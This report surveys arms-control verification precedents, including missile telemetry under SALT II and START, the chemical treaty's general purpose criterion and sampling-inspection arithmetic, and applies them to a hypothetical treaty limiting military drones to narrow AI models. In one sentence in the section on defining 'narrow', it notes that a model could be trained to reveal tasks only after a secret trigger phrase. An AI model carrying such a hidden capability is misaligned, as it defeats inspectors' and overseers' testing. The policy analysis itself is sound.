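# Arms-control precedents for verifying software and dual-use capabilities

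## What verification means and why software is hard to verify

Arms control agreements limit the weapons that states may build, test, deploy or use. Verification means gathering evidence on whether a party is keeping such an agreement and judging compliance from that evidence. States have four long-standing ways to verify weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses: they exchange measurements from missile flight tests, may demand short-notice inspections of chemical sites, visit the foreign buyers of sensitive exports, and submit their nuclear material to international accounting. Researchers now ask whether anything similar could work for artificial intelligence (AI), including the AI that armed forces install in weapons. An AI model is a computer file, whereas most of what inspectors have checked so far is metal, chemicals or radioactive material.

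### From obligation to judgement

An obligation can be verified only if it separates what is permitted from what is forbidden clearly enough for a foreign inspector to tell them apart. START, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces, had 124 agreed definitions, and its 2010 successor, New START, had 90 (Ifft, 2014, *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*). The 2002 Moscow Treaty had no agreed definitions. In it, the United States and Russia each promised to have no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads at the end of 2012, but they never agreed on what counted as one. Each side declared its own number, and neither could confirm the other's (Congressional Research Service, 2011, *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*).

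Next, each party declares what it has and where, and reports any changes. In New START's first eleven months, the two states exchanged more than 1,700 notifications. Every missile and heavy bomber carried a unique identifying number so inspectors could recognise it if they saw it again. Monitoring means collecting data by satellite, sensor or visit to compare with the declaration.

Governments make the final judgement on compliance. An inspection team may report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation". Ifft's *Witness for the Prosecution* gives two reasons for this rule: it makes visits less confrontational, and a finding of a violation may need evidence that the team in the field never sees.

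The judgement can be wrong even when the data are good. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited the size of American and Soviet underground nuclear explosions, and American analysts estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves, with a correction for local geology. In 1987 that correction was much too low. Government bodies split three to three on whether a Soviet violation was probable. President Reagan broke the tie by charging a "likely" violation, and President Bush dropped the charge in 1990, after new measurements at the Soviet test site. *Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister, 2005) gives this account. Hafemeister was the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing in 1987 and believes that politics shaped the finding.

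### How much certainty is enough

No treaty is perfectly verifiable, so governments need a standard short of certainty. American officials have used much the same standard since the 1970s. Paul Nitze, defending the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles (the INF Treaty), told senators that if the other side exceeded the limits in a militarily significant way, the United States should be able to detect it "in time to respond effectively" and deny the other side any benefit. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk. The Reagan administration had already renamed the standard from "adequate" to "effective" verification, arguing that even harmless cheating had political consequences. The Congressional Research Service found that, in Senate testimony, the two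 standards amounted to nearly the same thing.

Significance and time both matter in Nitze's test. The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk was a clear breach of the 1972 treaty on missile defences, yet Hafemeister judges it militarily insignificant because it could not have done much to help shoot down American missiles. Whether a violation is detected in time depends on how quickly a small violation can grow into a large one and how long the other side needs to answer it.

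How much doubt to accept is a political choice. Early in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but Daley (2026) observes in *Proving the Negative* that none of them had derived either number. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

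### Watching from outside and inspecting on site

One of the two main ways states monitor one another is through national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, radars and listening posts for watching another state from outside. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, remarked that the treaties of the 1970s did not define the term, though they defined far more trivial ones in meticulous detail. A state would run such systems even without a treaty, but a treaty adds a promise not to interfere with them or hide forbidden things from them.

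On-site inspection puts people or sensors on the other state's territory and requires that state's consent. New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, ten at sites with deployed weapons and eight at sites with non-deployed ones.

Satellite images and on-site inspections yield different evidence. Edenburn and Trost (2000), in *Ballistic Missile Silo Door Monitoring Analysis*, analysed a case in which the warheads had been removed from 154 Russian SS-18 missiles under a proposed deal. A satellite cannot see into a closed silo, so it would have to photograph a crew while it was putting warheads back, which they assumed takes 12 hours per missile. An inspector who has the silo opened can see whether the warheads are there, whenever the crew did the work. But inspections are infrequent, and if Russia reloaded eight missiles a day, ten inspections a year would have had slightly less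 than a 25 per cent chance of detecting the reloading before the whole force was armed again. To have a 90 per cent chance before 30 missiles were ready, the United States would have needed roughly 2,000 inspections a year, or some 9,000 satellite images.

Many treaties provide for neither method. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues) reports an analysis of Uppsala University's database of arms control agreements, done at a research workshop the university held in April 2026. It sorts 128 treaties, dated from 1817 to 2021, into four levels of oversight: verification by a body with rights of access, self-reporting that nobody checks, consultation, and no oversight. Nearly 40 per cent had no oversight, the largest group. One of the article's headings gives this as 40 per cent of "all regulated weapons", but the analysis counts agreements,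 so a treaty on a minor weapon counts as much as one on nuclear arms. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), which maintains the database, separately analysed 99 verification mechanisms in 33 of the treaties in it.

New agreements with independent verification have also become rarer. Tefera and colleagues found 17 in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, expired in February 2026. Their top category is loose. They describe it as access for an independent body, but their examples include the INF Treaty and START, under which the two parties inspected each other.

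### What a sample of inspections can find

Inspectors can rarely look at everything, so they check a sample. Suppose a share *p* of all items violate the agreement and inspectors check *n* items at random. Each check misses with probability 1 − *p*, all *n* checks miss with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of finding at least one violation is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If one item in ten is in violation, the chance that ten random checks will find at least one violation is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. Twenty-two checks raise the chance to 90 per cent. If only one item in a hundred is in violation, inspectors need 230 checks to reach 90 per cent. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (2021), by Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, explains that the main measure of effectiveness for International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors is usually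 a similar probability, that of identifying at least one defective item if a state has diverted a set amount of nuclear material.

The formula assumes that each check is an independent draw and that inspectors recognise every violation they meet. *Exploring Possibilities* (Kim and Ham, 2018) relaxes both assumptions for North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear complex, which has about 400 buildings. It supposes that five buildings hide something and that inspectors would notice it nine times in ten. Inspectors would then need 164 inspections for a 90 per cent chance of at least one discovery. The simple formula, adjusted for missed violations, gives 204 because it allows the same building to be drawn twice.

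A larger weakness is the list from which inspectors sample. Kim and Ham note that the calculation omits any site the inspectors don't know about. The inspected side may also tamper with the population before inspectors sample it, a problem that Dresher (1962) treated in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* as a game between inspector and cheater. Both weaknesses are acute for software.

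### What a trained model is

A trained AI model consists mainly of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a computer adjusts these numbers until the model does its task well. It then saves them to a file, which any computer with enough memory and suitable software can use to run the model.

The size of the file follows from the number of parameters and the number of bits that store each one. There are eight bits in a byte, so Raschka, in *LLM Memory Calculator*, multiplies parameters by bits and divides by eight. For a model with 7 billion parameters at 16 bits each:

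7,000,000,000 × 16 ÷ 8 = 14,000,000,000 bytes, or 14 gigabytes (GB).

For a model with 1 trillion parameters at 4 bits each:

1,000,000,000,000 × 4 ÷ 8 = 500,000,000,000 bytes, or 500 GB.

Both cases are realistic. Mistral AI, a French developer, lists its 7.3-billion-parameter model at 14.6 GB in 16-bit form and 3.65 GB in 4-bit form. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, offers a trillion-parameter model, *Kimi K2 Thinking*, for download in 4-bit form. The Mistral model fits on a cheap memory stick, and *Kimi K2 Thinking* fits on a pocket-sized drive.

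An inspector who opened such a file would see billions of unlabeled numbers. Researchers are trying to work out from these numbers what a model has learned, but Fujimoto and Benz judge in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) that their methods do not yet give conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept. Fujimoto and Benz contrast this with the INF Treaty, whose inspectors could tell a banned SS-20 missile from a permitted SS-25 by measuring neutrons.

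### The running case: a promise to field only narrow models

Suppose two rival states promise each other that all their fielded models, meaning the AI models installed in weapons and military systems in service, will be narrow. A narrow model does one kind of task. For example, a drone's target recogniser marks the tanks in camera images. A general model can do many kinds of task, including ones it was not built for. In the same drone, it might also plan routes, interpret orders and choose among targets. Each state wants to check that the other has kept its promise.

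The promise is hypothetical, but a United Nations expert group has had a mandate for 2024–26 to formulate elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. SIPRI reports that states still disagreed in 2025 over what to ban and what merely to restrict. Rajan and Badman (2025) argue that weapons which use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions could cause unanticipated escalation and be unreliable in unfamiliar surroundings. States with those worries might well prefer that the other side's drones carry models with a small, testable range of behaviour.

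The obligation to keep a model "narrow" is itself hard to write, because the word describes what the model is able to do. Ifft warns against loose talk of capability in compliance disputes, because any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry has the "capability" to make biological weapons. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers devices that could verify the AI in military systems, leaves open how to turn such a commitment into a rule that can be checked technically without exposing the rest of the system.

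### Copying, updating and concealment

Even a well-written promise would be hard to monitor for three reasons. One is that software is easy to copy. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium because weapon-usable material is the hardest part of a bomb to get, and because both metals are rare and emit radiation. But someone who has one copy of a model can make a thousand at almost no cost, and deleting one copy does not show that the others were deleted. Some very large models are already public. In July 2026, Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that anyone may download, modify and run, according to *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* (Leung, 2026).

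The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, concludes that applying arms control's "count-and-cap" logic to AI is a category error. That objection is stronger against a limit on how many models a state may own than against the promise about drones. Inspectors can still count drones, though they have trouble learning which file each one carries.

Software updates can quickly make an inspection's result outdated. In the Sandia calculation, a crew needed 12 hours to rearm one SS-18, and inspectors would still have had to visit thousands of times a year. A 14 GB file crosses a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about two minutes. A state could also send the same update to all its drones, so *p* in the sampling formula could go from zero to one overnight, and a clean sample in May would be poor evidence about June. This undermines the "in time" part of Nitze's standard.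 Daley similarly argues that a regime that finds a forbidden model only after its owner has trained and copied it "provides information, not a warning". *AI Verification*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore pairs the initial inspection with measures against later tampering, including hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file.

The remaining difficulty is that software is easy to hide. Ifft expects small, easily hidden objects to be the hardest to discover and gives nuclear warheads as the obvious example, but a warhead emits radiation and needs guards, while a general model stored on an ordinary military server has no such signature. Even with access to an AI data centre, inspectors would find no physical traces that separate permitted from prohibited computations, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025). Many proposals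 for AI inspection therefore concentrate on chips and data centres, which are visible.

In the running case, a satellite can photograph the drone but not the file inside it that contains the target recogniser. An inspector with physical access to the drone could copy the file, but the drone's owner has good reason to refuse, because a rival with a copy can study how to fool the recogniser.

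## Objects, activities, capabilities and purposes: what an inspector can check

An arms control rule can limit four kinds of thing. An object is something inspectors can find, recognise and count, such as a warhead. An activity is something people do over time, such as testing a missile in flight. A capability is what a thing could do if its owner wanted it to, such as how far a missile could fly. A purpose is what the owner intends to use the thing for.

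Objects, activities, capabilities and purposes each need different evidence. To check objects, inspectors need access to the places where they might be and a reliable way to recognise them. Inspectors have to observe activities as they happen or find the traces and records they leave behind. Capabilities can't be observed directly, so inspectors infer them from designs and tests. A test flight of 4,000 kilometres proves that a missile can go that far, but not that it can go no farther. Purposes exist in plans and in people's heads, so inspectors have to rely on circumstances, such as where a thing is, how much of it there is and whether the owner's explanation fits.

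### Five test cases

Sarin, a nerve agent, is almost a forbidden object. It has almost no civilian use, chemical analysis can identify it, and tonnes of it in a warehouse would be strong evidence of a weapons programme. But the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention lets states make small amounts for medical research and work on protection against chemical attack, so a few grams in a defence laboratory do not by themselves show a violation.

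Thiodiglycol is a precursor, or ingredient, of mustard gas, but factories also use it in inks and dyes. Inspectors can identify it in a sample, but they would expect to find it at a dye factory. They therefore have to find out how much the factory bought, how much dye it made and where any remaining thiodiglycol went.

A gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning cylinder that separates the uranium atoms that sustain a chain reaction from the heavier ones that do not. It is a distinctive object, but a plant that uses centrifuges can make either fuel for power stations or material for bombs. The difference is in the activity of enrichment, which inspectors can check by measuring how enriched the product is.

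An AI chip is a processor designed to train and run AI models. Inspectors can count chips, but chips are harder to detect than uranium because they emit no radiation. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), citing Sastry and colleagues, describes this as a limit of the nuclear comparison. A chip's data sheet lists its capability in calculations per second. But inspectors can't tell by looking at a chip whether it was used to train a model for weapons or for weather forecasting.

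An inspector who has a model's weights can easily identify them by computing the file's hash and comparing it with a declared one. The hash gives no information about what the model can do. The weights also do not determine the model's purpose, because one office can use the model to sort supply orders while another uses it to choose targets.

### How the chemical treaty defines a weapon by its purpose

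The Chemical Weapons Convention had to ban weapons made from substances that industry uses every day. A plain list of banned chemicals would have missed any agent invented later. It would also have either outlawed chlorine, which waterworks use as a disinfectant, or permitted it even though Germany used it as a weapon at Ypres in the First World War.

The Chemical Weapons Convention treats every toxic chemical and precursor as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose. The exemption applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes", according to the treaty text published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). This definition is known as the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes are peaceful work such as industry, farming and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that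 do not depend on toxicity, such as fuel; and law enforcement.

The types and quantities of chemicals held must be consistent with a permitted purpose, a condition that OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls the "principle of consistency". *Fundamental Provisions*, by India's treaty authority NACWC, describes this condition as an objective element alongside intent, and inspectors can check it. A laboratory that tests gas masks can justify holding a few grams of sarin but not ten tonnes. The type of chemical must also fit the purpose. The American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* notes that police may use some toxic chemicals but could not use nerve gas to capture escaping prisoners.

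The convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. They direct routine inspections but do not define what a weapon is, so the ban covers new, unlisted agents that inspectors do not routinely look for. The American analysis nevertheless predicted that most governments would concentrate on the lists.

Equipment must meet a stricter test to count as a weapon. A shell counts if it is specifically designed to cause harm by releasing toxic chemicals. An artillery piece or aircraft that could deliver such a shell does not count, because it has other uses.

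A ban on purposes can also work without any measure of quantity. The international protocol on blinding lasers prohibits laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness but does not limit a laser's power. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, consider the ban successful so far.

### When civilian and military uses look alike

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that a dual-use technology does not defeat an agreement merely by being dual-use. Their argument has four premises:

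1. To verify a limit on a weapon, a state must be able to tell forbidden military activity from permitted civilian activity.
2. The more alike the two look, the more information the state needs, until it must either improve its spying or ask for intrusive inspections.
3. Inspections also reveal secrets outside the agreement, and they reveal more when many other weapons and industries use the same technology.
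4. States refuse inspections that would cost them more in security than the agreement is worth.

We should therefore expect agreements to fail where military use is hard to tell from civilian use and the technology is deeply integrated into both sectors. One side then needs inspections that the other cannot accept. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone".

They call the first variable distinguishability and judge it by four features: the technology's physical properties, how developers make it, how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly an owner could convert a civilian version to military use. The second variable, integration, depends on how many uses the technology has in each sector and how cheaply users can adopt it. They tested the theory on 24 weapon technologies in 29 episodes, because some technologies changed over time.

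| Military use easy to tell apart? | Integration | Episodes | Examples | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Low | 2 | Long-range rockets after 1970, early satellites | Few obstacles |
| No | Low | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology | Intrusive inspections, which states can tolerate |
| Yes | High | 16 | Warships, aircraft | Outside monitoring or restricted inspections |
| No | High | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006, satellites since 1970 | No workable agreement |

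Space technology went from the best category for arms control to the worst. In 1966, American analysts thought the Soviet Union would find it extremely difficult to hide bombs in orbit, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty relied on national intelligence to detect them. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and the American and Soviet armed forces were coming to depend on satellites. When the two countries discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, which the United States regarded as civilian. Talks failed three times between 1978 and 1989. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that the inspections needed for a ban could reveal enough information to "create an unacceptable risk".

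Civilian and military nuclear programmes also look alike in their early stages, yet states accepted inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe argue that they did so because nuclear plants are isolated from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. In 1967, West German officials feared that inspectors would steal nuclear technology, but did not mention any danger to their other defences.

The theory fits this record, but the dead zone contains only five episodes. In one of them, biotechnology, states agreed to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. Vaynman and Volpe count it as support for the theory because of its serious verification problems. That is reasonable if the theory predicts which agreements states can verify, but it makes the theory a weaker guide to which agreements they will sign. Politics also matters. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement*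 (2026), attributes some agreements, and how closely they are monitored, to uncertainty about domestic political change.

Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control AI to face "insurmountable challenges", but their data include no comparable technology. They left out components, such as microprocessors, and enabling technologies, such as electricity, and they describe AI as an enabling technology. They argue that including these technologies would have made their result look stronger, because no international agreement limits them, but they concede that states had little to gain from limiting them in the first place. Their forecast for AI therefore rests more on their reasoning than on their data. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports that Baker is more hopeful, provided that monitoring concentrates on things such as chips.

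Governments can also change how easy it is to tell military and civilian versions of a technology apart, as Vaynman and Volpe point out in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. In the 1960s, military missiles and space rockets stood on similar launch pads. The superpowers then put their missiles in underground silos to protect them from attack, which also made them easy to tell from space rockets. Armed forces could similarly run their AI on separate networks or special hardware, or give it a digital watermark that civilian models lack. These measures would help a state that wants to show what it has, but a state hiding a model would leave out the watermark.

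### Enough access to reassure, but not enough to help an attacker

Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain why states engage in expensive arms races, because a state could let its rival inspect whatever it liked. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a state may refuse such inspection because the rival would also learn how to attack it.

In their model, one state may arm in secret while another monitors it. If we leave out a small discount for delay, monitoring deters secret arming when

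[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the agreement saves by preventing conflict or an arms race, so it is the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance and withdraw as punishment. G is the cheater's gain from success, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the cheater's expected loss, and the right side its expected gain.

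With illustrative values of S = 10, G = 40 and k = 1, if a secret effort has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, monitoring must have at least a 22 per cent chance of exposing it. If the chance of success doubles to 20 per cent, the required chance of exposure rises to 62.5 per cent.

This sets a minimum amount of monitoring. There is also a maximum, because inspections may reveal so much about the other state's defences that the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting that knowledge than by keeping the agreement. An agreement is possible only if the minimum does not exceed the maximum.

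Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is Coe and Vaynman's starkest case. To confirm that Iraq had given up its banned weapons, inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question his Special Security Office, which also protected him at a time when the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections, which senior American officials took as a sign of guilt. In the early 1930s, Britain resisted inspections of its forces for fear of revealing how low its stocks of war material were. But it accepted limits on large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards.

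Negotiators can sometimes reduce how much an inspection reveals. In the first round of talks on the INF Treaty, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, but it later realized it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive plants. American officials then devised a sensor for the exit of a missile factory. It could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

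The Iraqi case depends on an untestable judgement about what Saddam would have allowed if inspections had not endangered him. The model also assumes that monitoring produces no false alarms. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results, but that a high rate would make agreements harder to sustain. False alarms could matter a good deal for AI, since experts may disagree about how general an AI model is.

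The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited their missiles in the SALT I agreement of 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success to better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe attribute it to the growing difference between missiles and space rockets. If the first explanation is right, better instruments might make AI agreements possible too, but if the second is right, armed forces may have to redesign their AI systems before anyone can inspect them.

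Daley doubts that better instruments would be enough. The software that detects a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from the same data, so a state may respond to a rival's better analysis by handing over less. He proposes that monitoring should have "filterability", meaning that it separates the answer about compliance from everything else and that the inspected state can check this. The INF sensor did something similar for missiles, but Daley considers it unproven for large AI data centres.

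### Is "narrow" an object, a capability or a purpose?

Every drone in the running case is military, so an inspector checking whether a state has kept its promise has to tell a permitted model from a forbidden one, rather than military use from civilian. Hickey, another scholar whom *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* discusses, also applies distinguishability to permitted and restricted AI systems. The promise scores poorly on distinguishability, because two drones look the same whichever model they carry. Integration may also be high. If missiles and ground vehicles use the same target recogniser, an inspector who studies it in one drone learns about those systems too.

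Coe and Vaynman's floor is high here because a crew can quickly load a new model at almost any base. They draw a similar contrast in nuclear weapons production. Making bomb material requires a few large plants and a lot of time, but turning it into a weapon is a small job that a state could do at many military bases, so a ban on that step needs more intrusive inspection. The ceiling is low because a copy of the target recogniser would help a rival fool it.

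How much an inspector needs to see depends on what "narrow" means. If it refers to purpose, a drone complies as long as its owner installed the model only to recognise tanks. Inspectors could read design documents and check what the rest of the drone does with the model's output. But the owner could install a general model, use it only for tanks until a war, and then use it for other tasks. The chemical treaty's approach to equipment would not help, because it exempts aircraft for having many uses, which is what the drone promise forbids.

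"Narrow" ordinarily describes a lack of capability, but the word still needs a definition. In their 2025 chapter, Vaynman and Volpe count chatbots as "narrow" because they are contrasting them with a future AI that could match people at most economically valuable work. Under that definition, an owner could put a chatbot on a drone and still claim to have kept the promise.

Suppose the two states agree that a narrow model will be capable of only its declared task. An inspector can prove a violation by finding one other task that the model does well. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence of compliance, because nobody can test every task and the owner may have trained the model to perform some tasks only after receiving a secret phrase.

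The states could make inspection easier by limiting objects instead of capability, for instance by capping the memory in each drone. With 1 GB, a drone could not hold even the 3.65 GB version of Mistral AI's model, but it would have ample room for a compact image recogniser. This borrows the chemical treaty's idea that quantity should fit the declared purpose, although here the quantity is the size of the model, not the number of copies. Lamberth and Scharre likewise suggest regulating features that outsiders can observe, such as a system's size, weight and payload. A memory cap would become less effective as developers fit more ability into smaller models, and a drone with a radio link could use a general model running elsewhere.

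CSET proposes checking whether the AI in a weapon could control functions that the agreement regulates. If the agreement forbids AI from firing the weapon, for example, the inspector examines a limited part of the software to see whether the model's output can reach the trigger. This is easier than determining what the model can do in general, but the agreement would then limit what models may control instead of requiring the models to be narrow.

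The two states could also approve particular models and record their hashes. Inspectors would then only have to check that each drone carries an approved file, which is a question about an object. But before approving a file, the states would have to judge what the model can do, and its owner would have to let a rival test it.

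## Judging capability from tests: missile telemetry under SALT II, START and New START

Measurements from a missile's test flight show how heavy a payload it can carry, which a photograph does not. Between 1972 and 2009, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, tied several treaty limits to what each had seen the other's weapons do in tests. Under START and New START, they also exchanged recordings of test-flight measurements.

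### Why a missile broadcasts its own measurements

A long-range missile has two or three stages, each with its own engine and fuel, and each stage falls away as it burns out. Engineers fit a test missile with sensors that measure its acceleration and temperatures and record when each stage separates. They seldom get the missile back, so a transmitter on board sends the measurements by radio to receivers on land and at sea. *New START Treaty and Telemetry* (2010), a fact sheet from the State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, calls this data "telemetry".

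A rival with a receiver in range can record the same broadcast. Until the Iranian revolution of 1979, the United States listened to Soviet tests from two stations in northern Iran. The recorded numbers are unlabelled, but some are easy to identify. A reading that climbs steadily while an engine burns and drops to zero when the engine stops is very probably acceleration.

### From acceleration to payload

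A missile's throw-weight is roughly the weight it can send towards a target after its last main stage burns out. It includes the warheads, any decoys and the small powered platform, or "bus", that releases the warheads. Analysts can estimate it from Newton's second law, by which thrust equals mass times acceleration. If an engine's thrust stays constant, the missile's acceleration increases as it burns fuel and gets lighter.

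Let *B* be the mass of fuel burned and *M* the mass that remains when the engine stops. The acceleration due to thrust is *a*₀ at the start of the burn and *a*₁ at the end. The thrust is the same at both moments, so

(*M* + *B*) × *a*₀ = *M* × *a*₁, which gives *M* = *B* ÷ (*a*₁/*a*₀ − 1).

Suppose acceleration rises from 20 to 50 metres per second squared (m/s²) while the last stage burns 30 tonnes of fuel. The remaining mass is then 30 ÷ (50/20 − 1) = 20 tonnes. If the empty stage weighs 3 tonnes, the payload is 17 tonnes. These are round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. The heaviest Soviet missile, the SS-18, had a throw-weight of only about 8.8 tonnes.

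The payload estimate also depends on the other inputs. If analysts put the fuel at 33 tonnes instead of 30, they get a payload of 19 tonnes. If the thrust falls by 5 per cent during the burn but they assume it is constant, they get 17 tonnes instead of about 15.4. Readings such as the pressure inside the engine help them avoid these mistakes, so a rival wants more telemetry than the acceleration alone.

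Telemetry also helps a rival count warheads. A missile's bus, the stage that carries the warheads, turns and adjusts its speed before releasing each one, and each release shows up in the measurements. A bus can also go through these motions without releasing anything. The Congressional Research Service notes that monitors counted these simulated releases as well as real ones when judging how many warheads a missile might carry.

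### The type rule and the encryption dispute in SALT II

SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in June 1979, limited each side to 820 launchers for land-based missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Each side could count the other's silos in satellite images, but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone.

The negotiators solved this with a type rule. Once a missile had flown with two or more independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as a multiple-warhead missile, even if others had flown with only one. A similar rule for launchers deliberately counted too many. At Derazhnya and Pervomaisk in Ukraine, some Soviet silos held single-warhead missiles but looked much like neighbouring silos for multiple-warhead ones, and the Soviet Union eventually agreed to count them all as multiple-warhead launchers. The treaty also barred each side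 from putting more warheads on an existing type of land-based missile than that type had already carried in a test.

These rules made test data valuable. In July and December 1978 the Soviet Union encrypted part of the telemetry from tests of the SS-18, and the United States objected. As a compromise, SALT II let each side deny the other telemetry by encrypting it, except "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty". A state could encrypt data on how well its warheads worked, but not data showing how many warheads a missile released.

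SALT II did not list the measurements that had to stay readable. Soviet engineers encrypted much of the telemetry from the new missiles of the early 1980s, and in January 1984 the Reagan administration charged that this broke the Soviet commitment. Soviet officials denied the charge and asked which measurements the United States needed. The United States refused to say, because the answer would have revealed what its listening posts could pick up and understand.

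SALT II allowed each side one new type of light land-based missile, and a missile counted as new if, among other things, its throw-weight differed from its predecessor's by more than 5 per cent. The Soviet Union had already used its allowance on the SS-24 and described the SS-25 as a modernised SS-13. The United States judged the SS-25's throw-weight to be well over the 5 per cent limit, while Soviet officials disputed the American figure for the older missile. In the worked example, a 5 per cent error in thrust changes the estimated payload by about 10 per cent, so checking a 5 per cent limit requires very good data. The Senate never voted on SALT II. Both governments said they would respect it anyway, but President Reagan abandoned its limits in 1986.

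### What START required

START relied on telemetry far more than SALT II did. It capped the combined throw-weight of each side's deployed missiles at 3,600 tonnes and assigned a number of warheads to each missile type, such as ten for the SS-18. It also dropped SALT II's test of whether encryption "impedes verification" and required each side to broadcast all measurements made on board during a flight test. The treaty banned encryption, jamming, narrow radio beams that the other side could not intercept, and "encapsulation" (storing the data in a capsule for later recovery instead of broadcasting it).

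START's *Protocol on Telemetric Information* (1991) allowed a few exceptions:

- A state could store data from a reentry vehicle, the shell that carries a warhead back through the atmosphere, while hot gas around the vehicle blocked radio signals. The American Minuteman II could store such data throughout its flight.
- A state could encrypt some data in tests of retired missile types, and in two tests a year of one existing type. Even then, it could encrypt only data about the front section, after that section had separated from the rest of the missile.
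- A state could never encrypt data about how the stages or the bus worked.

The Minuteman II received an exception because engineers had built it to store its reentry data and a redesign would have been difficult and expensive, according to the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*.

The testing state also had to hand over tapes of the telemetry within 50 days of the flight, a deadline the two sides later extended to 65 days. The tapes came with the "interpretive data" needed to read them, which gave the number of bits in a word, the number of words in a frame, and the position of each measurement in the frame. Each side supplied the other with playback machines, installed them and, if asked, trained the operators. A state that received a poor or incomplete tape could complain, and the sender then had 30 days to explain the fault or provide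 a better copy.

Within the same 65 days, the testing state had to supply an acceleration profile for every stage and the bus. The profile gave the missile's acceleration in three dimensions at least five times a second, to a precision better than 0.1 m/s². In the worked example, an error of 0.1 m/s² at both ends of the burn would change the payload by less than a quarter of a tonne, so acceleration would have been one of the smaller sources of error in the estimate.

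START required the interpretive data to include names and conversion formulas only for the recorded measurements needed to find the acceleration, the separation times and the warhead releases. This partly resembles the "filterability" that Daley wants for AI monitoring, but the rival also received the rest of the recording and could try to work out what it meant.

START did not require a state to make any particular measurement. If a missile carried no suitable sensors, the state still had to provide a profile, but could base it on engineering estimates. States had limited scope to cheat because their own engineers needed the measurements, and because a rival that had recorded the broadcast could compare it with the tape. A state that stored data during reentry also had to broadcast, where possible, what the same vehicle measured before and after. According to the American analysis, these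 broadcasts help the other side check that a tape is authentic.

A test shows how many warheads a missile type can release, but not how many a particular missile in a silo is carrying. START therefore also let inspectors check, ten times a year, that a deployed missile had no more reentry vehicles than the number assigned to its type.

### Why New START could do without telemetry

START expired in December 2009, and New START replaced it in February 2011. The new treaty counted the warheads actually on each missile, and did not limit throw-weight or the development of new missile types. Inspectors checked the warhead count by choosing one missile at a base and looking at its front end, so nobody needed to know how many warheads the type had released in tests. Robert Gates, the American defence secretary, said when the treaty was announced that the United States did not need telemetry to verify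 it.

The United States still wanted some exchange of telemetry under New START, to build confidence. Russia was developing new missiles while the United States only occasionally tested old ones, so Russian negotiators resisted, arguing that a full exchange would reveal much more about their forces. According to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, the two sides began to settle on a compromise in Moscow in January 2010, in which Russia would share data from a few flights a year and the United States would drop the general ban on encryption.

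New START's *Annex on Telemetric Information* and the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Agreement Number 2* (2012) set out the details. The two governments used the commission to settle how to carry out the treaty.

| | START | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Flights covered | All tests, with the exceptions above | An equal number for each side, at most five a year |
| Who chose the flights | Neither side | The state that launched the missile |
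| Encryption | Banned, with the exceptions above | Allowed on any launch not offered for exchange |
| Acceleration profile | Required | Not required |
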